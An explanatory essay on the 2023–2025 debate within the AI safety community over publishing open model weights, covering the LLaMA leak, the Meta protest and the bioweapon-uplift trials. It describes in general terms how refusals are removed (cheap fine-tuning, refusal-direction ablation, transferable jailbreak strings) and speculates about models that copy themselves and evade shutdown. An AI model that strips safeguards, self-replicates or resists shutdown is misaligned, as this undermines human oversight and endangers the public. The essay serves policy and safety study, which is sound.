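# The open-weights debate inside the AI safety community, 2023 to 2025

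## What releasing model weights means, and how the dispute began

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download, even if its developer does not publish the training data and code. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to an input such as a question. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. From 2023 to 2025, people who feared that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe disagreed about whether companies should publish the weights of their most powerful models. They argued mostly with one another, on the forums LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. A series of releases by Meta, which owns Facebook, started the dispute.

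### What a download gives the user

A large language model is a system that learns from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. Most people use one through a company's chat website or its API, which lets other programs send requests. The weights stay on the company's computers, so the company can monitor what users ask, filter requests and replies, ban abusers and change the model at any time. It may let customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples, but it can read those examples first.

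Someone who downloads the weights escapes all of this. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, explains how. The weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes, and people can copy and share them without leaving a trace. To run the model, a user also needs its architecture (the code that specifies its structure), which developers generally publish too, and some inference code, which is easy to write. Users can easily remove filters that a developer has wrapped around the model. For example, deleting a single line of code removes the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

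Seger and colleagues estimated the computing cost of training a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, at $10 million to $100 million in 2023. Fine-tuning a finished model costs less and takes roughly the knowledge of a graduate course in machine learning, plus suitable data and hardware. Releasing the weights therefore gives the public a model that only large technology companies, states and a few well-funded start-ups could afford to train.

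Safety fine-tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, builds some protection into the weights themselves. In *Public Weights?*, posted on the EA Forum, Kaufman (2023) explained that the developer shows the model many examples of someone asking how to cause harm and being told "no", and that anybody with the weights can undo this by training the model on "yes" examples.

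The developer also cannot recall the model. Seger and colleagues wrote that release has no "undo" function. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a repaired version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and a user who wants the flaw has a reason to keep the old copy. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argued that a company that discovers its model can help someone start a pandemic can restrict or modify the model if it is privately hosted, but is "out of luck" if the model is public.

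Anyone who has a model's weights can examine and change its internals, whereas an ordinary API returns only the model's output. Researchers want weights for this access, which is also largely what worries critics. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, requires it almost by definition, as Beren Millidge (2023) noted in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment*. Many methods of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, also require it because they change the weights or edit the model's internal activity as it runs.

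### Open weights and open source

Forum posts on the subject mostly say "open source", which is loose. Programmers settled the meaning of that term for software in 1998. An open-source licence has to meet ten criteria, among them free access to the source code, permission to make derived works, and no discrimination against any group of users or field of use. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source, yet the licence shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade anyone to train other language models on its outputs. Fortune (2023) described the first clause as a move to lock out rivals. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the definition, called Meta's label false and misleading. (Reporters could miss the point too: beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI* reproduces an IEEE Spectrum article according to which Meta released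 Llama 2 "without any restrictions".)

A model has more separable parts than an ordinary program. A developer can publish or withhold the training code, inference code, training data and weights separately. GPT-J, a 2021 language model, was released with all four. Some developers publish the weights and architecture but not the training data, and others let only approved applicants download anything.

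The licence hardly matters to the safety dispute. Seger and colleagues set it aside, arguing that a person planning serious harm will not be deterred by having to breach it. The two camps disagreed about whether strangers should be able to download the weights.

### Who was arguing

LessWrong is a discussion site with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI. The Alignment Forum is its companion for technical research, and the EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. Their members feared misuse, above all a terrorist making a biological weapon with a model's help. They also feared loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them. The extreme case is AI takeover. Millidge suspected that much of the disagreement over release came from different views about which of these dangers threatened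 humanity's existence.

Opposition to release was the more common view. Millidge called it "a common opinion" in the alignment community, and Sam Marks, in *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023), thought that many safety-minded people who hadn't looked closely at the issue vaguely assumed that open-sourcing powerful systems "should probably be banned". Staff at organisations that published on the risks, including GovAI and SecureBio, also wrote on the forums, so researchers could be answering critics of their papers in a comment thread within days.

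But the groups that built open models also had safety researchers. EleutherAI began in July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a chat server for people who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3, OpenAI's closed language model. Its members released GPT-J and, in early 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest open-source language model in the world. They had met safety objections from the start. In *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI described AI safety as one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important, and said it was "by now quite certain" that release would do net good because it would enable more safety research. When EleutherAI became a non-profit institute, it appointed a head of alignment, Curtis Huebner, alongside its executive director, Stella Biderman.

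*The View from 30,000 Feet*, a retrospective on LessWrong, records that two of its founders, Leahy and Black, left to start Conjecture, an alignment research organisation. Leahy had been one of the people who did most to make large models public, but he came to stand near the restrictive end of the argument. By November 2023 a defender of open models on LessWrong was citing him as someone whose projects wanted much lower limits on the computing power used in training than the US government had in mind.

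The AI safety community had worse relations with the wider open-source world than within its own forums. Marks worried that "AI safety vs. open source" would become a major conflict, and guessed that safety concerns had struggled to catch on at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because open-source ideals are so influential there.

### From the LLaMA leak to the Meta protest

Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence barred commercial use, and the company would grant access to the weights only case by case, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry.

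The arrangement lasted about a week, until somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan on 3 March and copies spread at once. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then open to the public. A Meta spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that the company also said it would continue with open research.

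People in AI safety reacted quickly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the more models are in circulation, "the more you're rolling the dice" on somebody finding a dangerous feature in one of them. The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish tweeted, "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea," according to Future Timeline's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

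In June, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They granted that open models can let more people find and fix weaknesses, and can keep a few corporations from dominating the field. But they complained that Meta seemed to have made no meaningful risk assessment before a leak it should have foreseen, and asked whether it had considered offering researchers an API instead.

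On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, the successor to the model whose weights had leaked, and this time made the weights free for research and commercial use. The company reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model. It defended openness partly on safety grounds, arguing that outside developers could stress-test the models and help fix them. Meta released both the pretrained base model and chat versions that had been through safety fine-tuning and adversarial testing. The organisers of an upcoming protest pointed out, in a notice carried by insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), that the base model had no safety fine-tuning to remove.

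The activist Holly Elmore announced that protest on the EA Forum on 19 September. It took place on Friday 29 September 2023, outside Meta's office at 250 Howard Street in San Francisco, with a 4pm start so that the protesters could talk to employees leaving work. Elmore (2023), in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, listed three demands:

- that Meta stop the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights;
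- that it take AI risks seriously;
- that it take responsibility for harms its AIs cause.

The original list also accused Meta of taking advantage of the goodwill of the open-source community with models that were never open source. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected in the comments that this was "the exact opposite" of the other complaints, because the protesters wanted Meta to be less open but were also criticizing it for not being open enough. Elmore defended the point at first, then removed it two days before the event as too confusing.

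Ngo also objected to the opening of Elmore's post, which called Meta's frontier models "fundamentally unsafe", and this objection foreshadowed much of the later debate. He wrote that the existing models were nowhere near as dangerous as the systems most safety people worry about. He expected the Llama releases so far to prove clearly beneficial, and urged the organisers to aim at Meta's policy for future models. Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe because of what people could do with them, and that later ones would be worse. Readers gave Ngo's comment a slightly higher score than the announcement. Others disputed the choice of target. One commenter argued that Meta lagged behind three rivals who talked about safety while racing ahead. Matthew Barnett planned to attend, although he doubted that anyone should try to stop AI development just then and thought the current Llama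 models harmless. Evidently, people could oppose publishing weights together while disagreeing about most other questions.

### Papers and posts, October and November 2023

GovAI's paper, also published at the end of September, recommended that developers keep some highly capable future models closed, at least at first, and that governments enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough. A month later President Biden's executive order on AI instructed the Commerce Department to study models with "widely available" weights. As quoted in GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*, the order named both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks". Some defenders of open models read it as a step towards prohibition. One commenter on LessWrong thought it quite possible that open models above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best system at the time, would be illegal within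 two years, but no such ban followed.

The forums' busiest stretch began on 31 October, when Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), including Ladish, reported in *BadLlama* that they had cheaply removed the safety fine-tuning from a Llama 2 chat model. A few days earlier, Kaufman's colleagues at SecureBio had posted a preprint on whether released weights could help people obtain pandemic viruses. Kaufman's *Public Weights?*, published on 2 November, praised the preprint but complained that it did not separate its claim about how easily safeguards can be removed from its claim about how much then-current models help without them.

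Later the same day, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn posted *Propaganda or Science* (2023) on LessWrong, attacking the evidence about bioterrorism cited in GovAI's paper and others like it. It became the most upvoted piece of the season, with 194 points and 79 comments on GreaterWrong's *Open Source AI* list, which mirrors LessWrong's. People who had co-written the GovAI and SecureBio papers joined the thread. Within hours, freedomandutility took the argument to the EA Forum in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (2023).

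Much of the thread was about the distinction Ngo had pressed on Elmore, between existing models and future ones. One participant protested that nobody serious thought existing models posed a major biological risk. Another replied that safety advocates kept sliding between the two, and that no outsider could tell which future models they would ever allow anyone to publish. The GovAI paper had stated in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the distinction, but maintained that the paper made somewhat different claims in different places.

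Marks's post, published on 3 November, included a proposal to release models once society has prepared for the dangers they bring. It is the only post from that week on the AI Alignment Forum's *Open Source AI* list. Daniel Filan, who also interviewed Elizabeth Seger for the podcast AXRP, published a short post on the 4th, and Millidge's defence of open models followed on the 5th. On 27 November Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published an essay in favour of speeding up defensive and decentralised technology.

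### The positions and the questions between them

Opponents of release argue that publishing the weights of a powerful enough model is irreversible and would arm terrorists and rogue AI systems. Supporters argue that release helps safety research and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. A third group, which included Marks and later Ngo, would allow the release only of models well behind the frontier, so that people have time to find the dangers and prepare for them.

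Much of the dispute is about facts. People disagree about uplift, also called marginal risk, which is how much a model helps someone do harm beyond what the internet and textbooks already allow. They also disagree about how much safety research depends on weights that anyone can download, and how much outsiders could do through special access granted by a company. Finally, they disagree about whether publishing weights would spread control of AI widely or leave it with the few firms that can afford to train the next model.

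The last is the frontier lag, the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. In November 2023 Marks estimated the lag at about two years, judging Llama 2 a little worse than a closed OpenAI model 20 months older. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a much more recent blog post, puts it at about six months and describes it as steady for several years, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's estimate.

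## The case against releasing powerful models

Opponents of release put their case more or less strongly, but most versions combine four claims:

1. Nobody can take back a model's weights after publishing them.
2. Users can train away the model's refusals.
3. Some future model will be able to help a few people kill a very large number of others.
4. Developers must therefore assess that danger before release, and keep a model closed if the danger outweighs the benefits.

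Critics mostly left the irreversibility alone. They fought over the claim about mass killing, and especially over whether anyone had evidence for it.

### GovAI's version and a stronger one

Programmers have published source code for decades, and on the whole this has made software safer, because outsiders find flaws and help fix them. Seger and colleagues accepted this but expected that releasing highly capable AI models would help attackers more than defenders. Someone with the weights can disable a model's safeguards and train it to have dangerous new abilities. Defenders have a harder job than programmers fixing a bug, because research on a model's flaws is slow and expensive, and the fixes are often complicated and hard to apply.

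Releasing a model's weights can also make closed models easier to attack. Seger and colleagues pointed to an experiment in which researchers used the weights of open models, including Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

They thought that publication had done substantial net good so far, and they did not call any existing model too risky. They wanted developers to assess each highly capable model before release, and especially thoroughly because release cannot be undone. The assessment should cover what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning, so testers need to be able to fine-tune it themselves. A model that fails might still become safe to publish later, once society has better defences.

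It is hard to tell from the paper how soon to expect a model to fail. The paper calls it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to make some extreme risks real, but declines in a footnote to predict how risky that generation would be. The two statements are compatible, since a precaution isn't a forecast, but critics had some reason to complain that they couldn't tell which models the paper was about.

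Zvi Mowshowitz, whose long weekly surveys of AI news also appear on LessWrong, argued that open weights are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. His position was stronger than that of Seger and colleagues, who hoped that improved safety mechanisms might eventually make some withheld models safe enough to release. If Mowshowitz is right, no such mechanism is possible, and release is acceptable only when the model is too weak to do great harm or the world can withstand the harm it does.

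### Training away refusals

Two experiments on Llama 2 tested whether a model's refusals survive the release of its weights. In BadLlama, from Ladish's organisation, Palisade Research, Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to undo the safety fine-tuning of the 13-billion-weight chat model, which kept its general capabilities. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and Rogers-Smith reported the same result for three sizes of the chat model and for Mixtral, another open model, also for less than $200. The largest Llama then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two test sets, and its results on two tests of general ability held up.

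Meta had invested heavily in the refusal training that these teams removed. The results leave little doubt that anyone with some skill and a few hundred dollars can remove such training from released weights.

The studies that removed models' refusals don't show that the models' answers would help anyone cause a catastrophe. A model that never refuses can still be wrong, or can repeat information the same person could find in a library. Lermen and Rogers-Smith acknowledged "considerable uncertainty" about the dangers of current models and, like Gade and colleagues, based their warning on future ones. The argument therefore needs separate evidence of uplift, meaning that a model helps someone do more harm than they could without it. In 2023, most people looked for that evidence in biology.

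### The bioweapons dispute

The case relied mostly on two studies, both with Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as senior author. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) described a class exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots supplied a good deal of relevant information, and the team concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as someone credibly identifies them.

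The other study was the SecureBio preprint that Kaufman had praised and criticized, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023). Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues ran a hackathon in which participants tried to learn how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. Participants typed openly malicious requests into two copies of Llama 2, one of which the team had tuned to drop its refusals. By 1a3orn's account, they found several but not all of the necessary steps. The team concluded that releasing more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were.

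Neither study had a comparison group that used only the internet. Without one, nobody can tell whether the chatbots gave participants anything that a search engine would not have. This omission was at the centre of 1a3orn's attack. *Propaganda or Science* set two tests that evidence on the subject should pass:

- Substitution: the model must provide information that people can't easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos.
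- Blocker: lack of that information must be a significant part of what stops people from making biological weapons.

1a3orn illustrated the blocker test by comparing biological weapons with nuclear ones. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. If knowledge accounts for only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a perfect tutor would remove only 0.1% of the difficulty.

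1a3orn followed the citations on biological risk in GovAI's paper and found no good evidence behind them. The best evidence came from Anthropic, whose experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models. The company judged that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker compared with the internet alone, though probably only a little so far. It published this judgement without the data. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that within two to three years AI systems might be able to fill in all the missing steps in making a biological weapon.

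The most hostile part of the post concerned money. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to effective altruism, had given at least $5 million to GovAI and about $1.4 million to SecureBio. 1a3orn offered two explanations: Open Philanthropy had funded honest research that happened to lack control groups, or it had paid for citations to support a ban that its grantees already wanted. The truth may lie between the two. Commenters objected that Open Philanthropy had also funded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose researcher had written the paper 1a3orn cited in support of the blocker test. The money may help explain why so many papers leaned the same way, but it has no bearing on whether the experiments were sound, and 1a3orn largely won that argument.

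One of the SecureBio authors replied in the comments that the team had discussed a search-engine control before the hackathon and decided against it. The author conceded that without this control, the paper could not show that current open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts. A co-author of the GovAI paper also said the criticism of the cited literature was valid. Another SecureBio employee added that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants laws passed on secret evidence has to be beyond reproach in the reasoning they do show.

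The SecureBio author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a language model is useful because it works as a cheap expert who answers follow-up questions, much as a senior student helps a newcomer in a laboratory. The author added that anyone who doubted this should be willing to bet that language models would have almost no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years. 1a3orn replied that if the danger lies in innocent questions about laboratory work, closed models will answer them too, so keeping weights private achieves little. This objection is harder to answer than the one about control groups, because it would still apply even if there were perfect evidence that AI helps attackers.

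### What controlled trials have found since

RAND, an American policy research institute, was already working on a study with the missing control group, which it published in 2024. It randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack using either a language model and the internet or the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates such studies, reports no significant uplift (p = 0.64, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three). The teams used models with safeguards on and lost time to refusals, so the study is a poor guide to a released model whose safeguards have been removed. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with 100 experts and students found at most a mild effect, which was also not significant.

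In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialties on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, partly because of its own small trials with novices. Participants using Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the control group, compared with 1.70 times for those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The safeguards included filters on what users ask and receive, which a developer can't enforce after publishing a model's weights.

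Two larger studies then produced results that seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and some problems took up to 13 hours. The language models clearly passed the substitution test. Novices who had them were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

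In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without guidance, on tasks that model the making of a virus. Half could use the leading AI models, with the companies' safety filters turned off, and the other half had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps, however, and the researchers' best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold gain.

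Novices with AI could answer the questions but mostly couldn't do the work, which seems to support the blocker test. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates that reading using the participants' notebooks. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the problem seemed to be clumsiness at the bench. But only 29 of the 56 had used a plan that could work. Many of the others failed at a step they could have solved on a computer, and the models had often given bad advice. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

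*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) went further, arguing that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The five internet-only novices who finished the sequence give this some support. They managed without AI, but they had a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to find.

People with training matter as well as novices, because they have less to learn and are closer to being dangerous. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks when they used AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet, though graders found no plan fully workable.

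Even a large uplift would not lead directly to deaths. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial would correspond to a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. On this evidence, Amodei's timetable was too early for hands-on work but roughly right for knowledge, and the claim that no evidence exists, which was fair in 2023, is out of date.

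The trials are less direct evidence about open weights, because the main models tested were closed. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards. As long as closed models' safeguards are this easy to get around, 1a3orn's objection holds, and publishing weights adds less risk than the argument assumes. That added risk grows as the safeguards on closed models improve.

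### Filtering the training data, and what counts as acceptable risk

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Seger and colleagues gave the example of Stable Diffusion. After users disabled its filter, the developer removed inappropriate images from the training data of later versions. A revised version of the SecureBio preprint stated that extra training on virology papers had taught Llama 2 nothing. 1a3orn argued that if this was true, a developer could leave virology out of the training data and release the model safely.

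*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering biological-threat material out of a language model's training data gave protection that withstood later fine-tuning much better than refusal training does. This weakens the claim that users can undo a developer's safeguards, and it counts against Mowshowitz's "nothing can fix this". It doesn't refute the claim, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks or loss of control, where the dangerous skills are largely the programming and planning that customers want.

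Filtering training data works only if developers do it. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI published an open-weight model called Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company filtered sexual content and personal data from the training material but left filters for specific harms to future work. Beam scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test where 33% is enough to beat the median expert. The twelve other open models in the comparison also scored above 33%. The test covers routine laboratory knowledge, so it does not measure the ability to build a weapon.

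Reflection AI assessed Beam before release, as GovAI had asked. It rated the danger "Limited" for biological weapons, partly because it judged that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. This standard is reasonable for one company, since withholding Beam would not remove its rivals from the internet. But if every company applies it, each release can raise the baseline for the next, and the baseline never comes down because released weights cannot be recalled. Over many releases, the risk could grow to a level that no developer would have accepted in a single release.

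### Models that spread on their own

Some opponents worried more about the models themselves than about terrorists. A sufficiently capable system might copy itself to new computers, earn or steal money to pay for them, and evade attempts to shut it down. Seger and colleagues listed such abilities among the possible extreme risks but called them "more speculative" than the others. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and others pressed this concern on LessWrong in 2024, and Andrew Dickson returned to it in 2025.

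Open weights make it easier for a model to survive and spread on its own. A closed model would first have to get its weights out of the company's computers. Anyone can start a copy of an open model, and a single reckless user could instruct it to survive and spread. No company could then switch it off, so the developer would be unable to recall either the weights or the running system.

Richard Ngo replied that AI systems that copy themselves would gain little power by doing so. Even if models can replicate, a rogue copy might persist for years, as some computer viruses do, and still control very little. It would have only the computers it could rent or steal, while the companies and governments opposing it would have far more computing power and, as long as open models trail closed ones, better AI. The danger is greater if the copies can improve themselves or find human backers, or if open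 models get so close to closed ones that the defenders have no real advantage.

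## The case for releasing weights

Supporters of release argued mainly that AI safety researchers need weights to work with and that closed models give too much power to their owners. A person could accept either argument without the other. Beren Millidge and others who worked with open models made the research argument. Vitalik Buterin wrote the best-known statement of the worry about power, though his essays contain surprisingly little in favour of open weights.

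### What safety researchers do with weights

Millidge expected progress on alignment to come from many people changing real models and seeing what happened, rather than from a theoretical breakthrough. Millidge guessed that the alignment and interpretability teams at the largest companies had at most about 50 people each, or a few hundred altogether, while universities and hobbyists could supply far more. Company researchers might each get more done, Millidge argued, but they tend to try the same ideas because they work in large teams and follow their rivals closely.

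To show what was at stake, Millidge imagined that everyone had stopped releasing large models in 2019, leaving BERT, an early Google language model, as the last open one. Researchers could still have studied BERT and some image-recognition networks, but they would have lost almost all the later interpretability work on language models, which relied on GPT-2 and Llama. Researchers outside the big companies would also have been unable to experiment with training models on human ratings of their answers, work that happened almost entirely inside those companies until Llama.

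This argument is persuasive about past releases, but Seger and colleagues at GovAI also thought those releases had done more good than harm. It is harder to say whether safety research needs the weights of models strong enough to be dangerous, and Millidge didn't claim that it always would. Millidge assumed that open models stayed well behind the leading companies' systems, and said the argument would reverse if open models began advancing the frontier or if someone released agents that could escape their users and survive on the internet.

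Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at EleutherAI, made a related argument on the EA Forum in September 2023, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose argued that alignment improves through feedback from real systems, and that neural networks are "white boxes" because a researcher can read and change everything inside them, which nobody can do with a brain. Belrose was arguing against a halt to AI development rather than against closed weights, but researchers need a network's weights to inspect and change it in this way.

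Safety researchers most clearly need model weights for interpretability and unrestricted retraining. Plenty of other safety work doesn't require them, since anyone with API access can test whether a model lies or helps with crimes.

Open weights let researchers record and change a model's internal activity, which ordinary APIs don't allow. In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used this access to study refusals in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They recorded the activity of 13 open chat models reading harmful and harmless instructions, then subtracted the average for one kind from the average for the other. The difference was a "direction", a pattern of activity associated with refusing. When they erased this pattern, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Both sides of the debate can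 cite this work, because the method also lets anyone with a model's weights remove its refusals without retraining.

Research that involves retraining models only sometimes requires open weights. In early 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had trained GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, to write code with hidden security holes. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and didn't need the weights, but investigating the cause required more access. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion weights, then examined the models' internals to look for the cause.

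Seger and colleagues wanted developers to explore giving outsiders deeper access to models without publishing the weights. This might work nearly as well as release for a known team with a defined project. It would do less for an unknown student with an unusual idea, the kind of person Millidge's argument depends on. It would also let companies choose who investigates their products.

### Whether anyone uses the large models

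If the research argument is right that safety work needs the weights of powerful models, researchers should be using those weights when they become available. In 2025 a forum commenter looked for safety research on the large models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found almost none; researchers were working on small models instead.

Cost explains much of this. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, so running it takes a server full of expensive chips. DeepSeek also published much smaller models trained on R1's output, and a university group can run those on ordinary research hardware. The interpretability company Goodfire did study the internals of the full R1 within a few months of its release, but it is a funded start-up, not one of the thousands of tinkerers Millidge had in mind.

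Besides access to their internals, large open models can let safety researchers read their full reasoning. R1 can show this reasoning before it answers, and so can GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in 2025. Closed developers often hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which makes it harder for outsiders to see why a model acted as it did. This is a real advantage of open models, but a company could also provide full reasoning through an API without releasing weights.

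The evidence supports a narrower claim than Millidge's. Open weights have clearly helped safety research, but most of the help has come from models that were small for their time. Results on small models may not carry over to large ones, so researchers have reason to want the large ones too. Still, a developer that withheld only its largest model would hinder current research less than Millidge's argument implies.

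### Does release speed up AI progress?

If weights help safety researchers, they presumably also help people who want to make AI more powerful. LessWrong users argued about this in 2024, after Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of its Grok model. Some doubted that the Llama and Grok releases had brought human-level AI any closer, since neither release revealed an important new method.

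The best counterexample was Stable Diffusion. It was never the most advanced image generator, but its users invented ways to control a picture's layout, keep a character consistent across images, and merge several models into one. One participant saw the same thing beginning with language models, as hobbyists merged them and built agents. Another replied that merging had achieved almost nothing that mattered, and that people would have built the agents anyway through APIs.

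The stakes are higher if existing models are already close to human-level AI and lack only the right scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and check its work. Giving thousands of experimenters cheap access to the models could then bring human-level AI much sooner. One participant cited Connor Leahy as someone who took this possibility seriously.

Millidge accepted that releasing weights brings more people into the field and makes some of their work easier, but thought it helped safety more than capabilities. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build better models and can do so privately, and most people who want to build a product need only an API. Alignment research has no comparable source of money, and much of it needs the weights. A LessWrong user added that published weights are more useful to safety researchers, who want to check the properties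 of a finished model, than to capabilities researchers, who mainly want to know how to train a better one.

This argument seems right about the early Llama releases. DeepSeek complicates it. The company released R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason, and other groups soon began copying the method. The paper probably did more than the weights to speed up rivals. A developer can publish weights and keep its training methods private, so anyone who worries mainly about the pace of progress has more reason to object to the paper than to the weights.

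### Buterin's fear of a tiny elite

Some people on the forums hoped that one well-intentioned developer would reach powerful AI first and use it to keep everyone safe. Millidge thought this required too much trust in the developer's competence and values, and expected that no developer would get a decisive lead anyway. Buterin developed the concern about trust at much greater length.

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) appeared ten days after OpenAI's board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. Buterin thought the episode made the company's structure look like an "abject failure", because five people had made a momentous decision based on secret information and wouldn't explain it. OpenAI could serve more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin's larger fear was that similar technology would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five,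 keep "an iron fist over an entire country".

A regime with AI surveillance and a robot army might never fall. Rulers have always had limited attention, so they have to delegate to subordinates who don't fully carry out their wishes, and opponents find somewhere to regroup. Cameras and other sensors can now collect information about everyone, and AI can interpret it. Robot armies would remove another check, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

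Buterin also ran nine polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see a single group monopolise highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see it delayed by ten years for everyone. The proposed monopolists included companies, governments and international bodies. Delay won every poll, seven of them by at least two to one.

The samples were small, and people who answer Buterin's polls are unlikely to resemble the general public. The polls are also poor evidence for open weights, because they didn't offer immediate release to everyone as an option. They suggest that people who distrust a monopoly may prefer that nobody has the technology for a while. That is closer to what Holly Elmore and the other protesters outside Meta wanted than to what Meta was doing.

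### Defensive acceleration, and what it says about open models

Buterin proposed d/acc as an alternative, a programme to speed up technologies that protect people without putting a central authority in charge. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Effective altruists already had the idea of developing protective technology ahead of dangerous technology, and Buterin gave it a stronger democratic emphasis.

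In biology, d/acc means better indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local laboratories can make from published instructions. In computing, it means secure hardware and cryptography. It also covers tools that help people judge what is true, such as Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post when users who normally disagree approve the correction. Buterin's model was Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade, which helped it survive without a strong central government.

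If such defences worked, releasing a powerful model would be less dangerous, because clean air and fast vaccines would limit the harm a terrorist could do with its advice. But this makes d/acc a reason to build the defences before the release. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the problems Buterin cites as examples of people repairing the damage from technology, such as smog and the ozone hole, had existed for years before anyone fixed them. A bad enough AI disaster might leave nobody to repair the damage.

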